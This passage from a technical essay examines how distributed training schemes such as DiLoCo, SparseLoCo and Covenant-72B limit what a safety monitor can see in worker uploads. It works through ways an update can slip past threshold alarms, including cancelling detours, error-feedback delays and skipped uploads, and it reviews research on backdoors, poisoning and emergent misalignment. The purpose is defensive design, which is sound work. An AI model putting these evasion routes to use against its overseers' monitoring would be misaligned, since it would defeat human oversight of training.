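Movements in opposite directions cancel in the upload. Suppose a worker moves its model by 0.01 along a monitored direction in each of 15 steps, then moves it back over the next 15. After step 15, the model is 0.15 from where it started, but the upload after step 30 has a projection of zero along that direction. A monitor with an alarm at 0.10 can't distinguish this worker from one that never moved in that direction. As with a skipped upload under LAG, the temporary change never enters the shared model, though someone might keep the model from step 15.

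No trigger limits the size of such a detour, but AdamW limits it a little because it scales every entry of its steps. With the AdamW settings of Covenant-72B, an entry can change by at most about 1.2 times the learning rate per step, ignoring weight decay and the first few steps of training. At the peak learning rate of 0.00012, an entry can therefore move by 0.0021 in 15 steps. If all 72 billion entries did so, the model would end up at a distance of about 560 from its starting point, so this limit is useless for an alarm set at 0.10.

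Adding up the steps can also help a monitor, because a steady movement grows faster than random noise. For example, each of a worker's steps might move the model by 0.01 along the monitored direction, with independent random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.02. The movement is hard to find in any single step, but after 30 steps it adds up to 0.30, while the standard deviation of the total noise is only about 0.11. However, a harmful movement in just one of the 30 steps would be harder to find in the sum than if that step were uploaded separately.

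Comparing workers with one another is of limited help because even honest uploads differ considerably. Douillard and colleagues found that different workers' pseudo-gradients are almost perpendicular, except in the embedding, the part of the model that turns words into numbers. If eight pseudo-gradients are equally long and perpendicular to one another, each has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt8\approx0.35$ with their average.

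### Adapting the schedule to the training run

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLoCo*, come closest to using a trigger for language-model pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Their controller chooses the number of local steps in the next round from two quantities:

$$D=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|\Delta_m\|^2,\qquad C=\frac{M\|\bar\Delta\|^2}{D}.$$

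$D$ measures how far the workers moved, and $C$ measures how well they agree. $C$ is $M$ if all pseudo-gradients are identical, 1 if they are equally long and perpendicular, and 0 if they cancel completely. The controller compares both with typical values from earlier in the same run, after adjusting $D$ for the learning rate. It tries a longer interval unless the workers have drifted unusually far or disagreed unusually strongly, in which case it keeps or shortens the current one.

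He and colleagues tested this on a 215-million-parameter model with eight workers. Over 50,000 steps, the workers synchronized 73 times, compared with 100 in ordinary DiLoCo, and the validation loss was slightly lower (2.784 versus 2.802). Ordinary training with an exchange at every step still did better, at 2.723. The adaptive schedule alone doesn't explain the improvement over DiLoCo. In a test with four workers, the schedule alone saved the same 27% of synchronizations but gave a slightly higher loss than DiLoCo. The loss fell below DiLoCo's only when the outer step was also adjusted to the length of each round.

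All workers share the same interval, so they all upload at the same time. A monitor still receives a pseudo-gradient from every worker, but each one covers about 685 local steps on average instead of 500. The controller sets the interval before the round begins, so a change in a worker's behavior halfway through doesn't trigger an earlier upload. The controller may not react strongly afterwards either. If one of eight pseudo-gradients doubles in length, for instance, $\sqrt D$ rises by only 17%.

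The experiments are far smaller than Covenant-72B, though He and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with 49 synchronizations instead of 65. It is unknown whether the method works as well in pre-training at that size.

### Covenant-72B: sending one entry in 64

Covenant-72B combined a fixed schedule of 30 local steps with SparseLoCo, the compression method of Sarfi and colleagues. SparseLoCo divides each weight matrix into blocks of 64 by 64 entries. From each block of 4,096, a worker sends only the 64 entries with the largest absolute values. It needs 12 bits to give an entry's position in the block and 2 bits for its value, so a block takes

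$$64\times(12+2)=896\text{ bits}.$$

With 4 bytes per entry, the full block would take 131,072 bits, 146 times as many. Compared with the 2-byte entries in the earlier 144 GB example, the reduction is a factor of 73, so each upload is about 2 GB. At the assumed upload limit, this would take 143 seconds, about twice the reported communication time, which suggests that the actual connections were faster.

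Two bits allow only four values, so in the experiments by Sarfi and colleagues, the worker sorts the selected entries of each matrix into four equal ranges and replaces each entry with the average of its range. A monitor can see where the largest changes are and roughly what size and sign they have. This rounding did not measurably affect the loss in their 512-million-parameter tests, although rounding to one bit ruined training.

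The Gauntlet validator chooses among these uploads, and every participant downloads the chosen ones and uses them to update its own copy of the model. No central server averages them. This suits a monitor better than an all-reduce, because each upload remains a separate file. A monitor can read the same files as the validator, but to stop a harmful update it has to finish checking before the participants apply that update.

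### What stays in the error-feedback buffer

A worker that simply discarded the other 4,032 entries would lose most of what it had computed. SparseLoCo therefore uses error feedback, with a buffer $e$ for the unsent part. For one worker, the equations are

$$a^t=\beta e^t+\Delta^t,$$

$$\hat\Delta^t=Q\left(\text{Top-}k(a^t)\right),$$

$$e^{t+1}=a^t-\hat\Delta^t.$$

Here $a^t$ is the total waiting to go out, Top-$k$ selects the largest entries and $Q$ rounds them. The rounding error also goes into the buffer. In Covenant-72B, $\beta$ was 0.95, so everything in the buffer shrank by 5% per round. ($\beta$ no longer stands for the outer momentum, which SparseLoCo doesn't have.)

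The buffer delays small, steady changes and can suppress them completely. Suppose a worker sends an entry only when its total reaches a fixed cutoff $c$, and the local steps add the same amount $x$ to it in every round. If the worker hasn't sent the entry before, the total in round $n$ is

$$x\left(1+0.95+\dots+0.95^{n-1}\right)=20x\left(1-0.95^n\right).$$

| Change per round | First sent in | Local steps by then |
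|---|---|---|
| $c$ | Round 1 | 30 |
| $c/2$ | Round 3 | 90 |
| $c/10$ | Round 14 | 420 |
| $0.06c$ | Round 35 | 1,050 |
| $c/20$ or less | Never | — |

If the local steps add a tenth of the cutoff per round, the total is $0.97c$ in round 13 and passes the cutoff in round 14, at $1.02c$. By then the local steps have added $1.4c$, of which more than a quarter has decayed. If they add a twentieth or less per round, the total never reaches the cutoff, because the decay eventually removes as much per round as the local steps add.

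The cutoff varies because the 64 largest entries in a block are always sent, however small they are. An entry can therefore wait a long time in a block with many larger entries but be sent immediately in a block with few. A monitor can use this rule to bound the size of what it hasn't seen, since, apart from rounding, no unsent entry is larger than the smallest one sent. If that smallest entry has size $c$, the sent part of the block has a norm of at least $\sqrt{64}\,c=8c$, and the unsent part has a norm of at most $\sqrt{4032}\,c\approx63.5c$. The norm of the unsent part can thus be almost eight times that of the sent part.

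This happens when a change is spread evenly over the whole block. If every entry rises by the same small amount in each round, and the monitor measures the projection in exactly that direction, the first upload shows 1/64 of the true projection, or 1.6%. The worker then goes through the block 64 entries at a time, so 64 rounds, or 1,920 local steps, pass between uploads of the same entry. After the first full pass, each upload shows about 30% of the true projection, and the rest decays in the buffer. If the same change were concentrated in 64 entries, the monitor would see all of it in the first round, apart from rounding.

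What the worker doesn't send stays out of the shared model here too, but the delay also means that an upload can contain changes from much earlier rounds. In round 14 of the example, an upload still contains 51% of the change from round 1. A monitor that links an upload only to the data the worker used in the current round may therefore attribute it to the wrong data.

Making every worker send its full update would reduce the model's quality. In the 512-million-parameter tests, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.70 when it sent about 3% of the entries. When it sends all of them, it becomes DiLoCo without outer momentum, which had a loss of 2.87. Sarfi and colleagues think that the buffer takes over the role of momentum. A worker could still send its full update to the monitor, as long as it is left out of the average.

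The monitor can't reconstruct a worker's buffer from its uploads, because the buffer depends on pseudo-gradients that the worker never sent in full. When a participant leaves the run, its buffer is lost. This wasn't unusual in Covenant-72B, where at least 70 different participants contributed at some point but an average of fewer than 17 contributed per round.

### What the Gauntlet validator looks for

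Gauntlet already inspects uploads, so it is a natural starting point for a safety monitor. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, designed it to decide which participants to include and how much to pay them. Its loss test gives an upload from worker $m$ the score

$$\text{LossScore}_m=L(\theta,S)-L(\theta-\gamma\hat\Delta_m,S),$$

where $S$ is a random sample of the training data and $\gamma$ is a small step size. The scores vary a lot from round to round, so the validator uses them only to rank the participants it has tested together. From these rankings it maintains a long-term rating, much like the ratings of chess players.

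The validator then multiplies this rating by a second factor, which rises over time if a participant's updates help more on its assigned data than on other data. It also runs quick checks that participants upload on time and in the right format, and that two numbers they send from each part of their model match the validator's copy. Failing a quick check, which includes not uploading, reduces the second factor by 25%, so five failures in a row leave 24% of it. A worker that followed a trigger rule and sent nothing because little had changed would therefore soon lose its place in the run.

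The loss test takes a lot of computation, so the validator applies it only to a random sample of participants. In an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the validator could test five participants per round, while 15 contributed to each model update. At least ten of the 15 uploads therefore entered the model each round without a new loss test. Sampling is enough to rank participants over thousands of rounds, but a safety monitor that has to catch a single harmful upload would need to check every upload.

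Even a full loss test wouldn't find most hidden behavior. Suppose an update makes the model misbehave after a secret phrase but otherwise improves it. The phrase almost certainly doesn't occur in the validator's sample, so the update gets a good score. The test would probably also miss harmful behavior that shows up in one text out of 100,000. A sample of 100 texts has a 0.1% chance of including such a text, and if the loss on these texts rises by 2, the average over all texts rises by only 0.00002.

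Lidin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that participants can behave maliciously in ways the scores miss, and that one bad upload can do damage before the validator lowers the sender's score. To reduce this risk, Covenant-72B scaled each contribution relative to the median size, which prevents a huge update from dominating the average but doesn't change the update's direction.

The validator also doesn't know how a participant produced its update. Participants in the 1.2-billion-parameter run could change the training script, and in the first half the model learned faster than in a comparable run with the default amount of data. Some participants had probably processed more data than the default or tuned their settings. A monitor therefore can't assume that an upload comes from a particular number of AdamW steps, and the limit of 1.2 learning rates per step no longer applies.

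### Decoupled DiLoCo: merging whatever is available

Decoupled DiLoCo is designed for a single operator whose hardware fails often. In the most extreme simulations, each of 2.4 million chips fails about once a year, so on average one fails every 13 seconds. Douillard and colleagues therefore divide the machines into independent groups called learners, usually eight. A central program, the syncer, merges their models and takes the outer steps. In simulations with 1.2 million chips, this design kept 88% of computing capacity in productive use, compared with 58% for standard training that could drop failed machines and continue.

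The learners never wait for each other. A round of merging works as follows:

1. After every local step, each learner sends the syncer a short message with its step number. The message also states how many steps it has taken, and how many tokens (pieces of text) it has processed, since it last received each part of the model.
2. The syncer waits until it has heard from a minimum number of learners, the quorum, and then usually a little longer for others to report.
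3. It fetches one of 24 fragments of the model from every learner that has reported.
4. It merges these fragments, takes an outer step and sends the new fragment to all learners, which overwrite their own versions with it.

The syncer fetches a different fragment at the next step, so it fetches each fragment every 24 steps. In most experiments the quorum was a single learner. With that quorum, the extra waiting time raised the average score on image tasks from 25.7 to 37.0 on a mix of fast and slow chips, almost the same as when the syncer waited for all eight learners. It also lets a monitor inspect more learners in each merge.

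The syncer fetches a learner's fragments at different steps, so together they form a model that the learner never had. If it fetches the first fragment at step 24 and the last at step 47, the changes in the first come from steps 1 to 24 and those in the last from steps 24 to 47. A monitor that combines all 24 fragments therefore can't reliably test how the learner's model behaves. It can still add up projections fragment by fragment, or test the merged model at the syncer. Learners also keep a copy of their current model in ordinary memory, and in principle a monitor could request all the fragments of one copy.

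A learner that misses a merge loses its work on that fragment. The syncer gives it a weight of zero and later sends it the merged fragment, which replaces the learner's own version. This discards up to 24 steps of changes to the fragment, or more after a longer absence, before they reach the syncer or a monitor. The changes may still have some influence through the learner's other fragments and its AdamW averages.

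After a long failure, a learner copies the model and the AdamW averages directly from a healthy learner, bypassing the syncer. A monitor at the syncer doesn't see this transfer and would have to inspect it separately.

### Silence from failure

In Decoupled DiLoCo, unlike in LAG, there is no limit on how far a learner may have moved while silent. It may have stopped, or it may be training at full speed with a broken connection. A monitor shouldn't reuse a silent learner's old score, just as the syncer doesn't reuse its old fragment.

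The short status messages help to establish later whether a silent learner had stopped or kept training. Suppose a learner goes silent after step 100 for as long as three steps normally take. If it reports step 101 when it returns, it had stopped, but if it reports step 104, it kept training and the monitor missed three steps. This works only if the learner reports honestly, and a dishonest learner has a reason to inflate the numbers because they also determine its weight in the merge.

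Covenant-72B likewise treats a missing upload as a fault. Neither system has a message for "nothing important has changed", so a monitor can't treat silence as a sign that all is well. A designer adding a trigger would also have to add such a message and stop Gauntlet from penalizing workers who use it.

### What a later investigation could recover

Decoupled DiLoCo can record what is needed to repeat a training run exactly, using little storage. The order in which messages arrive and machines fail affects the result, so the system can log this order, along with the token counts, on an "event tape". With the tape and the same program, data and starting model, an investigator could repeat the run bit for bit and inspect every local gradient, including those from changes that the learners never uploaded. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, but the investigator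 could repeat only part of it by starting from a saved checkpoint. If a learner secretly ran a different program, however, the repeated run would show what the learner should have done rather than what it did.

For Covenant-72B, the compressed uploads are enough to reconstruct the shared model in every round, provided someone also records which uploads the validator chose and how it scaled them. An average round processed about 200 million tokens, so the run took roughly 5,500 rounds. At 2 GB each, the uploads that entered the model would take up around 180 TB. The participants own the storage that holds them, so an organizer who wants a permanent record has to copy them during the run. That record would still lack the local steps and the error-feedback buffers.

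| System | What workers send | How often | What stays at the worker | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Gradients, combined by an all-reduce | Every step | Gradients of single examples | Only if workers log their gradients first |
| DiLoCo, as run by He and colleagues | Full pseudo-gradient | Every 500 steps | Local steps, AdamW averages | No, even saved uploads omit the local steps |
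| AutoLoCo | Full pseudo-gradient and a few statistics | Every 685 steps on average | Local steps, AdamW averages | No, for the same reason |
| Covenant-72B | 64 of every 4,096 entries, with 2-bit values | Every 30 steps | Local steps, AdamW averages, error-feedback buffer | Of the shared model, if someone copies the uploads |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | Status message and one of 24 model fragments | Every step, so each fragment every 24 steps | Local steps, AdamW averages, fragments from missed merges | Yes, by repeating the run from the event tape, if learners ran the right program |

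## Testing whether a small update can still be dangerous

In language models, a small change in the gradient can often cause a large change in behavior, because the direction of a change matters much more than its length. A small silence radius therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's behavior will change only slightly. However, much of the best-known evidence counts training examples or changed weights, and a designer can't use either count to set a threshold on length.

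### How much of a change can point one way

Suppose a silent worker's gradient has moved by at most $r$, and $u$ is a dangerous direction of length 1. In the worst case, all of this movement is along $u$. If the change instead points in a random direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, its squared length is on average spread evenly over $d$ perpendicular directions. The typical movement along $u$ is then only

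$$\frac{r}{\sqrt d}.$$

For a 72-billion-parameter model, $1/\sqrt d$ is about 0.0000037. With CSGD's radius of 0.129 from the nine-worker example, a random change would typically move the projection by 0.0000005, while the worst change would move it by the full 0.129. (This is a root mean square. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, use the average, $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, which is about 20% smaller.)

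Watching more directions hardly changes this. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that a random change to a model with $d$ parameters puts only about $k/d$ of its squared length into any fixed set of $k$ perpendicular directions. For a thousand directions and 72 billion parameters, the part of the change in those directions is 0.012% as long as the whole change.

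If updates were random, a worker would almost never cause harm by accident. But gradients follow the training data. Springer and colleagues approximate the damage that a small weight change $\Delta\theta$ does to a safety behavior, such as refusing harmful requests, by

$$\frac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta,$$

where the matrix $F$ measures how strongly the model's answers respond to movement in each direction. Suppose that ten directions have a sensitivity of 100 and the other billion have none. A change of length 0.1 along one of the ten does damage of 0.5. A random change of the same length does 100 million times less on average.

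The main result is that training can turn toward the sensitive directions even if it starts perpendicular to them, because the gradient changes as the model's parameters change. Under the paper's conditions, the distance travelled in sensitive directions grows at least with the square of training time, and the damage with its fourth power. At that rate, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. The proof covers only early training and assumes that the original model behaves ideally. Experiments on models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters confirm that a few directions dominate, but they don't test the fourth-power growth.

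### What the first upload already shows

Trigger rules help the monitor because they compare a worker's gradient with its last upload. If a worker's data are harmful from the start and its gradient keeps a projection of 0.50 along a dangerous direction, the first upload contains that full projection. Skipping later uploads therefore doesn't hide a steadily harmful worker from the monitor.

This works only if the monitor recognizes the harm in that upload and the gradient is steady. If the gradient turns during training, as in the theorem above, the first upload may look harmless. Suppose the projection starts at zero and grows by 0.01 per round while nothing else changes. With a radius of 0.129, the worker sends nothing for 12 rounds and uploads in the 13th. The trigger therefore limits how much the monitor can miss, but someone still has to show that 0.129 is harmless.

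Adam rescales each gradient entry, so a small gradient can still produce a full-size step. A parameter with a constant gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a constant gradient of 1, about one learning rate per step. Reversing the sign of a gradient entry changes it by twice its size. If a gradient has norm 1 and all its entries are equally large, a change within a radius of 0.129 can therefore reverse about 0.4% of them. In a 72-billion-parameter model, that is about 300 million entries, and Adam would eventually move each corresponding parameter a full step in the opposite direction. With a server, an unsent change stays out of the shared model, but the monitor can't tell whether the worker has started pushing those parameters the other way.

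### Equal sizes, different effects

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment that set to zero the weights that contribute most to harmful answers. A comparison run zeroed random weights, with the same number in each part of the model and the same distribution of magnitudes. The two changes therefore had nearly the same norm but different directions. Removing the selected weights sharply reduced harmful answers under four kinds of attack, while removing the random ones had essentially no effect on harmfulness or general ability. The effective change made the models safer in this case, but a monitor that measured only the norm couldn't have distinguished it from the random one.

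Peng and colleagues also tested the effect of size directly by adding random changes to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They scaled the changes to the size of each layer's weights and checked the resulting models on 80 harmful requests. The models refused about as reliably as before up to a certain distance from their original weights, then abruptly stopped refusing reliably. They call the safe region a "safety basin".

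The width of such a basin in random directions is a poor basis for a limit on the norm, because the basin may be much narrower in the worst direction. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two directions in Llama-2-7B. The model stayed safe over a long distance along the direction from the unaligned model to its safety-trained version, but safety declined quickly along the direction produced by fine-tuning on harmful examples. A norm limit would have to fit the narrowest part of the basin, which random sampling is very unlikely to find in a space with billions of dimensions.

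A designer can at least measure the slope in directions that are already under suspicion. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) defines the directional sensitivity at a point $\alpha$ along a direction $V$ as

$$\frac{\text{Safety}(\theta_0+(\alpha+\delta)V)-\text{Safety}(\theta_0+(\alpha-\delta)V)}{2\delta},$$

with $\delta=0.1$. If the safety score is 0.92 on one side and 0.80 on the other, the slope is $-0.6$. This is an estimate for one direction at one point, whereas a Lipschitz constant must hold for every direction.

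### Narrow training that changes a model broadly

In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests, with answers that contained insecure code and never mentioned the flaws. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave misaligned responses to eight unrelated questions about 20% of the time. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that it did not arise when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational. This is strong evidence that narrow data can have broad effects, but the experiment gives the number of training examples and doesn't measure the size of the update.

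Edward Turner and others soon reproduced the effect with rank-1 adapters. An adapter leaves a weight matrix frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, a rank-1 adapter has 10,240 trainable numbers instead of 26 million. Low rank doesn't limit the length of the update, since multiplying one of the thin matrices by 1,000 makes the update 1,000 times as long and leaves its rank at 1. The usual rank-1 setup also includes a large scaling factor of 256. The result shows that misalignment needs few independent directions, but it doesn't show whether a misaligning update can fit inside a small silence radius.

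Drake and Eberstadt (2026) come closer to separating size from direction in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code with adapters of different ranks. At rank 1, 10.4% of all responses were coherent and misaligned. The share fell to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Training all the weights instead moved the model's internal activations 1.75 times as far as the rank-1 adapter did, yet the share was only about 0.1%.

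They also tested the effect of the size of the weight change by training all the weights with a penalty on their distance from the original values. As the penalty grew, the model stopped learning to write insecure code (the rate fell from 9.9% to zero), but broad misalignment stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%. This shows that a smaller update doesn't create misalignment where there was none. The experiment can't show whether limiting the norm prevents misalignment in a run that otherwise produces it, which would be more useful for a designer to know.

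These results come from one family of models, and each rank was tested in only one run. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed no peak at low ranks. Training all the weights isn't generally safer, because doing so on bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses misaligned.

The most useful figure for a monitor is the share of the harmful update that pointed in the harmful direction, which was small. Drake and Eberstadt found a "persona" direction by comparing activations during misaligned and aligned responses. In the layers they examined, the insecure-code adapters had 3.7 times as much squared weight change along this direction as chance would predict, compared with 1.7 times for the secure-code adapters. For this model, chance predicts one part in 5,120 of the total squared change. The harmful updates therefore had about 2.7% of their length along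 the persona direction, and the harmless ones 1.8%. A threshold on total length would barely be affected by that difference.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, provide a little evidence in favor of measuring size. They trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice and reproduced emergent misalignment with both rank-1 and rank-32 adapters. With the rank-32 adapters, gradient norms were higher during the risky phases. This is directly relevant to a norm threshold, but I wouldn't rely on it yet, because the safe answers were originally much longer than the risky ones, and answer length can affect gradient size. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model's apparently rapid recovery after 40 safe examples largely disappeared. Earlier work had also linked sudden rotations of the adapter to the onset of misalignment, but they found that the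 two didn't consistently coincide.

Misalignment may not have a sharp onset that a threshold could detect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that in most runs, misalignment increased roughly logarithmically as the training loss fell. Training loss measures how well the model has learned the narrow task, not the amount of data or the size of the update.

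### Few documents and few changed weights

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 malicious documents compromised models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The study measures only the amount of data, so it can't show whether a norm threshold would have detected the documents.

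It does show how rare the evidence may be. Covenant-72B's training run accepted about 17 uploads in each of roughly 5,500 rounds. If 250 documents each appeared once in such a run, they would affect at most 0.3% of the uploads. Each document's gradient would also be averaged with many others. In a mini-batch of 1,000 examples, a document whose gradient differs by 20 from the average of the rest shifts the batch gradient by only 0.02.

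In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own answers. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after this stage and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changes from reinforcement learning were sparse but had almost full rank, so they did not lie in just a few directions.

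Part of this sparsity comes from how weights are compared. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001, which would include a weight that went from 0.0001 to 0.000105, a change of 5%. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test relative to each weight's size and found 36% to 92% unchanged. Models usually store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that rounds away very small changes. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

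None of these figures is a norm, which measures the length of an update. In a model with 72 billion weights, changing 1% of them by 0.001 each gives an update of length 27, which is 100 times the length of 0.27 from changing all of them by 0.000001. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports that updates stored in less than a kilobyte often came close to full fine-tuning, though only with reinforcement learning on large models. A monitor can't assume that a small file is harmless or infer the update's length from the file's size.

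The rounding also affects what a monitor can detect. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99% of BF16 weights stay the same from one reinforcement-learning step to the next, even though about 99% of gradient entries are nonzero. A weight must change by roughly 1/256 of its size before its rounded value changes. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 steps in the same direction. The trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small changes add up. A monitor that compares only the rounded models from consecutive steps can't detect a slow, steady change in a weight until the weight crosses a rounding boundary.

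Miahi and Belilovsky turned this into an upload rule, PULSELoCo. After several local steps, a worker sends only the entries whose pending change would alter the rounded weight and keeps the rest in an error-feedback buffer. In their largest test, PULSELoCo cut communication by a factor of more than 17 compared with DiLoCo, and the trained models performed equally well.

This is a rare case in which a small withheld change has no immediate effect on behavior, because a single worker's rounded model is exactly the same with or without the unsent entries. The server has the weights, so it can bound the norm of the unsent part at about 1/256 of the norm of the weights. The guarantee ends when the buffered changes become large enough to alter the rounded model, but the worker then has to send them.

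### What monitors can read from updates

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) looks for new behavior in the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Its method, WeightWatch, splits the difference for two matrices in every layer into perpendicular directions and keeps the 20 along which each matrix changed most. While the model is in use, WeightWatch measures how closely its activations align with each direction and raises an alarm if a value falls outside the range seen so far.

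The test used models with backdoors that make them drop their safety behavior when the input contains a trigger phrase, and models that developers had trained to forget certain topics.

| Fine-tuned models | Conversations correctly flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors added with adapters, 5 types | 100% for four types, 67% for the other | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoors added by training all weights, 3 types | 93–100% | 0.6% |
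| Backdoors added by poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Forgotten topics, 3 models | 36%, 91% and 95% | 0.7–1.8% |

These rates are impressive for a method that needs no examples of the harmful behavior, but WeightWatch flags conversations with a finished model, not uploads. A monitor could adapt it by applying an upload to a copy of the model and watching the directions that changed most. However, a harmful change that is small compared with the rest of the upload might not be among the top 20, and the tests don't cover ordinary pre-training updates.

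The false-alarm rates would also need to be lower. In a run with roughly 93,000 accepted uploads, as in Covenant-72B, a rate of 0.5% would mean about 470 false alarms. If only a few uploads were harmful, most alarms would be false.

Another problem arises during silence, because the top directions can turn sharply after a tiny change. Take a weight difference of

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.99\end{pmatrix}.$$

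If a worker's update is a 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries 1.01 and 1, its top direction is the first axis. Replacing both zeros with 0.005 moves the matrix by a distance of only 0.007 but turns its top direction by 22.5 degrees. So even when the silence radius is very small, a monitor can't assume that a silent worker's new update would have the same top directions as the last one it sent. The update's largest singular value, which measures its strength along the top direction, is a safer score because it can't change by more than the distance between the two matrices.

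Runjin Chen and others introduced persona vectors in 2025. Each vector is the difference between a model's average activations when its answers show a specific trait and when they don't. Projecting uploads onto such a vector would make an ideal monitor in theory, since projections take little compute and have a known Lipschitz constant. Drake and Eberstadt built a misalignment vector this way, without using any data from a misaligned model. Adding it to the activations made models misaligned, but harmful weight updates barely stood out along it, at 1.04 to 1.49 times chance for all kinds of fine-tuning. The clearer signal, 3.7 times chance, appeared only along the direction they had derived from models that were already misaligned.

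*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a group of persona directions from the activations throughout training prevented misalignment completely. Removing the same directions from the weight gradients left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without any filter. The two experiments trained different parts of the model, so the comparison is imperfect, but the results suggest that the gradient can produce the harmful behavior without pointing along the persona directions.

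It may work better to apply an update to a copy of the model and measure how its activations shift on fixed texts. In five pairs of runs, Drake and Eberstadt found an average shift of 7.9 units along their persona direction after adapter training on insecure code, and 0.4 after secure code. Even in a run with almost no misaligned responses, the shifts were 6.6 and 2.0. This looks promising, but they measured these shifts on the same answers they had used to derive the direction. On independent texts, training on insecure code still gave a higher value than training on secure code, but both shifts were negative in the instruction-tuned model. They don't propose an alarm threshold, so there are no detection or false-alarm rates.

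Springer and colleagues use their matrix $F$ to score an update by its overlap with the safety-sensitive directions. They estimated $F$ from 100 safe answers after compressing each weight matrix's updates to 4,096 numbers. When they trained all the weights, the score separated most harmful datasets from benign ones, but it missed a set of 100 apparently harmless examples that also weakened safety. When they trained adapters, it didn't separate them clearly. They don't report false-alarm rates. The square root of the score has a Lipschitz constant, so a monitor could at least calculate how much the score might change while a worker sends no updates.

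Better monitors can't catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that some backdoors are undetectable even with full access to the model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) notes that this full-access result covers only specific training algorithms.

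### Replaying a run with and without skipping

Since neither theory nor existing monitors settle how much a trigger rule hides, a designer should measure it. A replay test can do this with a single recorded run:

1. Train a small model in which every worker uploads its full gradient in every round. Give some workers known harmful data from a chosen round onward, and give others matched harmless data.
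2. Save all gradients, along with the models and the information needed to compute the thresholds.
3. Run the monitor on the complete record. Note which harmful workers it finds, how many rounds it takes and how often it flags a harmless worker.
4. Apply the trigger rule to the record and hide every gradient that the worker would not have sent. Run the same monitor again with the same alarm threshold.

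The following example shows why the delay and the detection rate both matter. One worker's projection onto a monitored direction rises, and nothing else changes. The silence radius is 0.129 and the alarm threshold is 0.40.

| Round | Current projection | Worker | Last projection uploaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | uploads | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.24 | silent | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.31 | silent | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.36 | uploads | 0.36 |
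| 5 | 0.42 | silent | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.47 | silent | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.50 | uploads | 0.50 |

The monitor raises the alarm in round 5 if it receives every gradient, but not until round 7 if the worker skips some. With skipping, it would never have raised the alarm if the projection had levelled off at 0.47. The monitor could instead raise an alarm whenever a silent worker's projection could be high enough to trigger one. The highest possible projection in round 5 is 0.489, so this policy would restore detection in that round, but it would also flag a harmless worker whose projection stayed at 0.36. The test should therefore report results for both policies, including false alarms.

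The test should also include a run that skips as many uploads as the trigger does, but chooses them at random. If the monitor does just as badly in that run, it is receiving too few uploads. If it does worse with the trigger, the trigger is skipping the uploads most useful to the monitor.

The bad medical advice that Drake and Eberstadt used would make a reasonable first dataset. When they trained all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model on it, about 24% of the model's responses were misaligned. There is also a matching set of good advice for the harmless workers. Each gradient takes about 15 GB at 2 bytes per entry, so storing the gradients from ten workers over 100 rounds would take about 15 TB. Insecure code is a poor choice at this size because it produced little misalignment in the smaller models.

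The test needs more than one run because workers that train the same model aren't independent. Even if skipping caused no missed detections among 60 independent harmful workers, the true rate of such misses could still be as high as about 5%. The designer should also set the alarm threshold on separate runs to avoid fitting it to the test.

A replay can't show how skipping uploads changes training. If the server had reused old gradients, the model would have followed a different path and the workers would have computed different gradients. A second run should therefore train with the trigger active while each worker saves its unsent gradients to a log that the server ignores. The monitor can then inspect the same run with and without the unsent gradients. If the replay and the second run agree, designers can compare many trigger rules by replay, which takes less compute.

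The papers on LAG, CSGD, CADA, EventGraD and event-triggered gossip don't include such a comparison. They report training progress and communication, and both can look excellent even when a monitor misses the uploads it needs.

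## Making the upload rule depend on what the monitor watches

The upload rules described so far depend on how far a gradient has moved, regardless of direction. If such a norm trigger prevents uploads that the monitor needs, the designer can add a monitor trigger, which makes a worker upload when the monitor's score has changed. The worker must then compute the score itself, which requires knowing at least part of the monitor's test.

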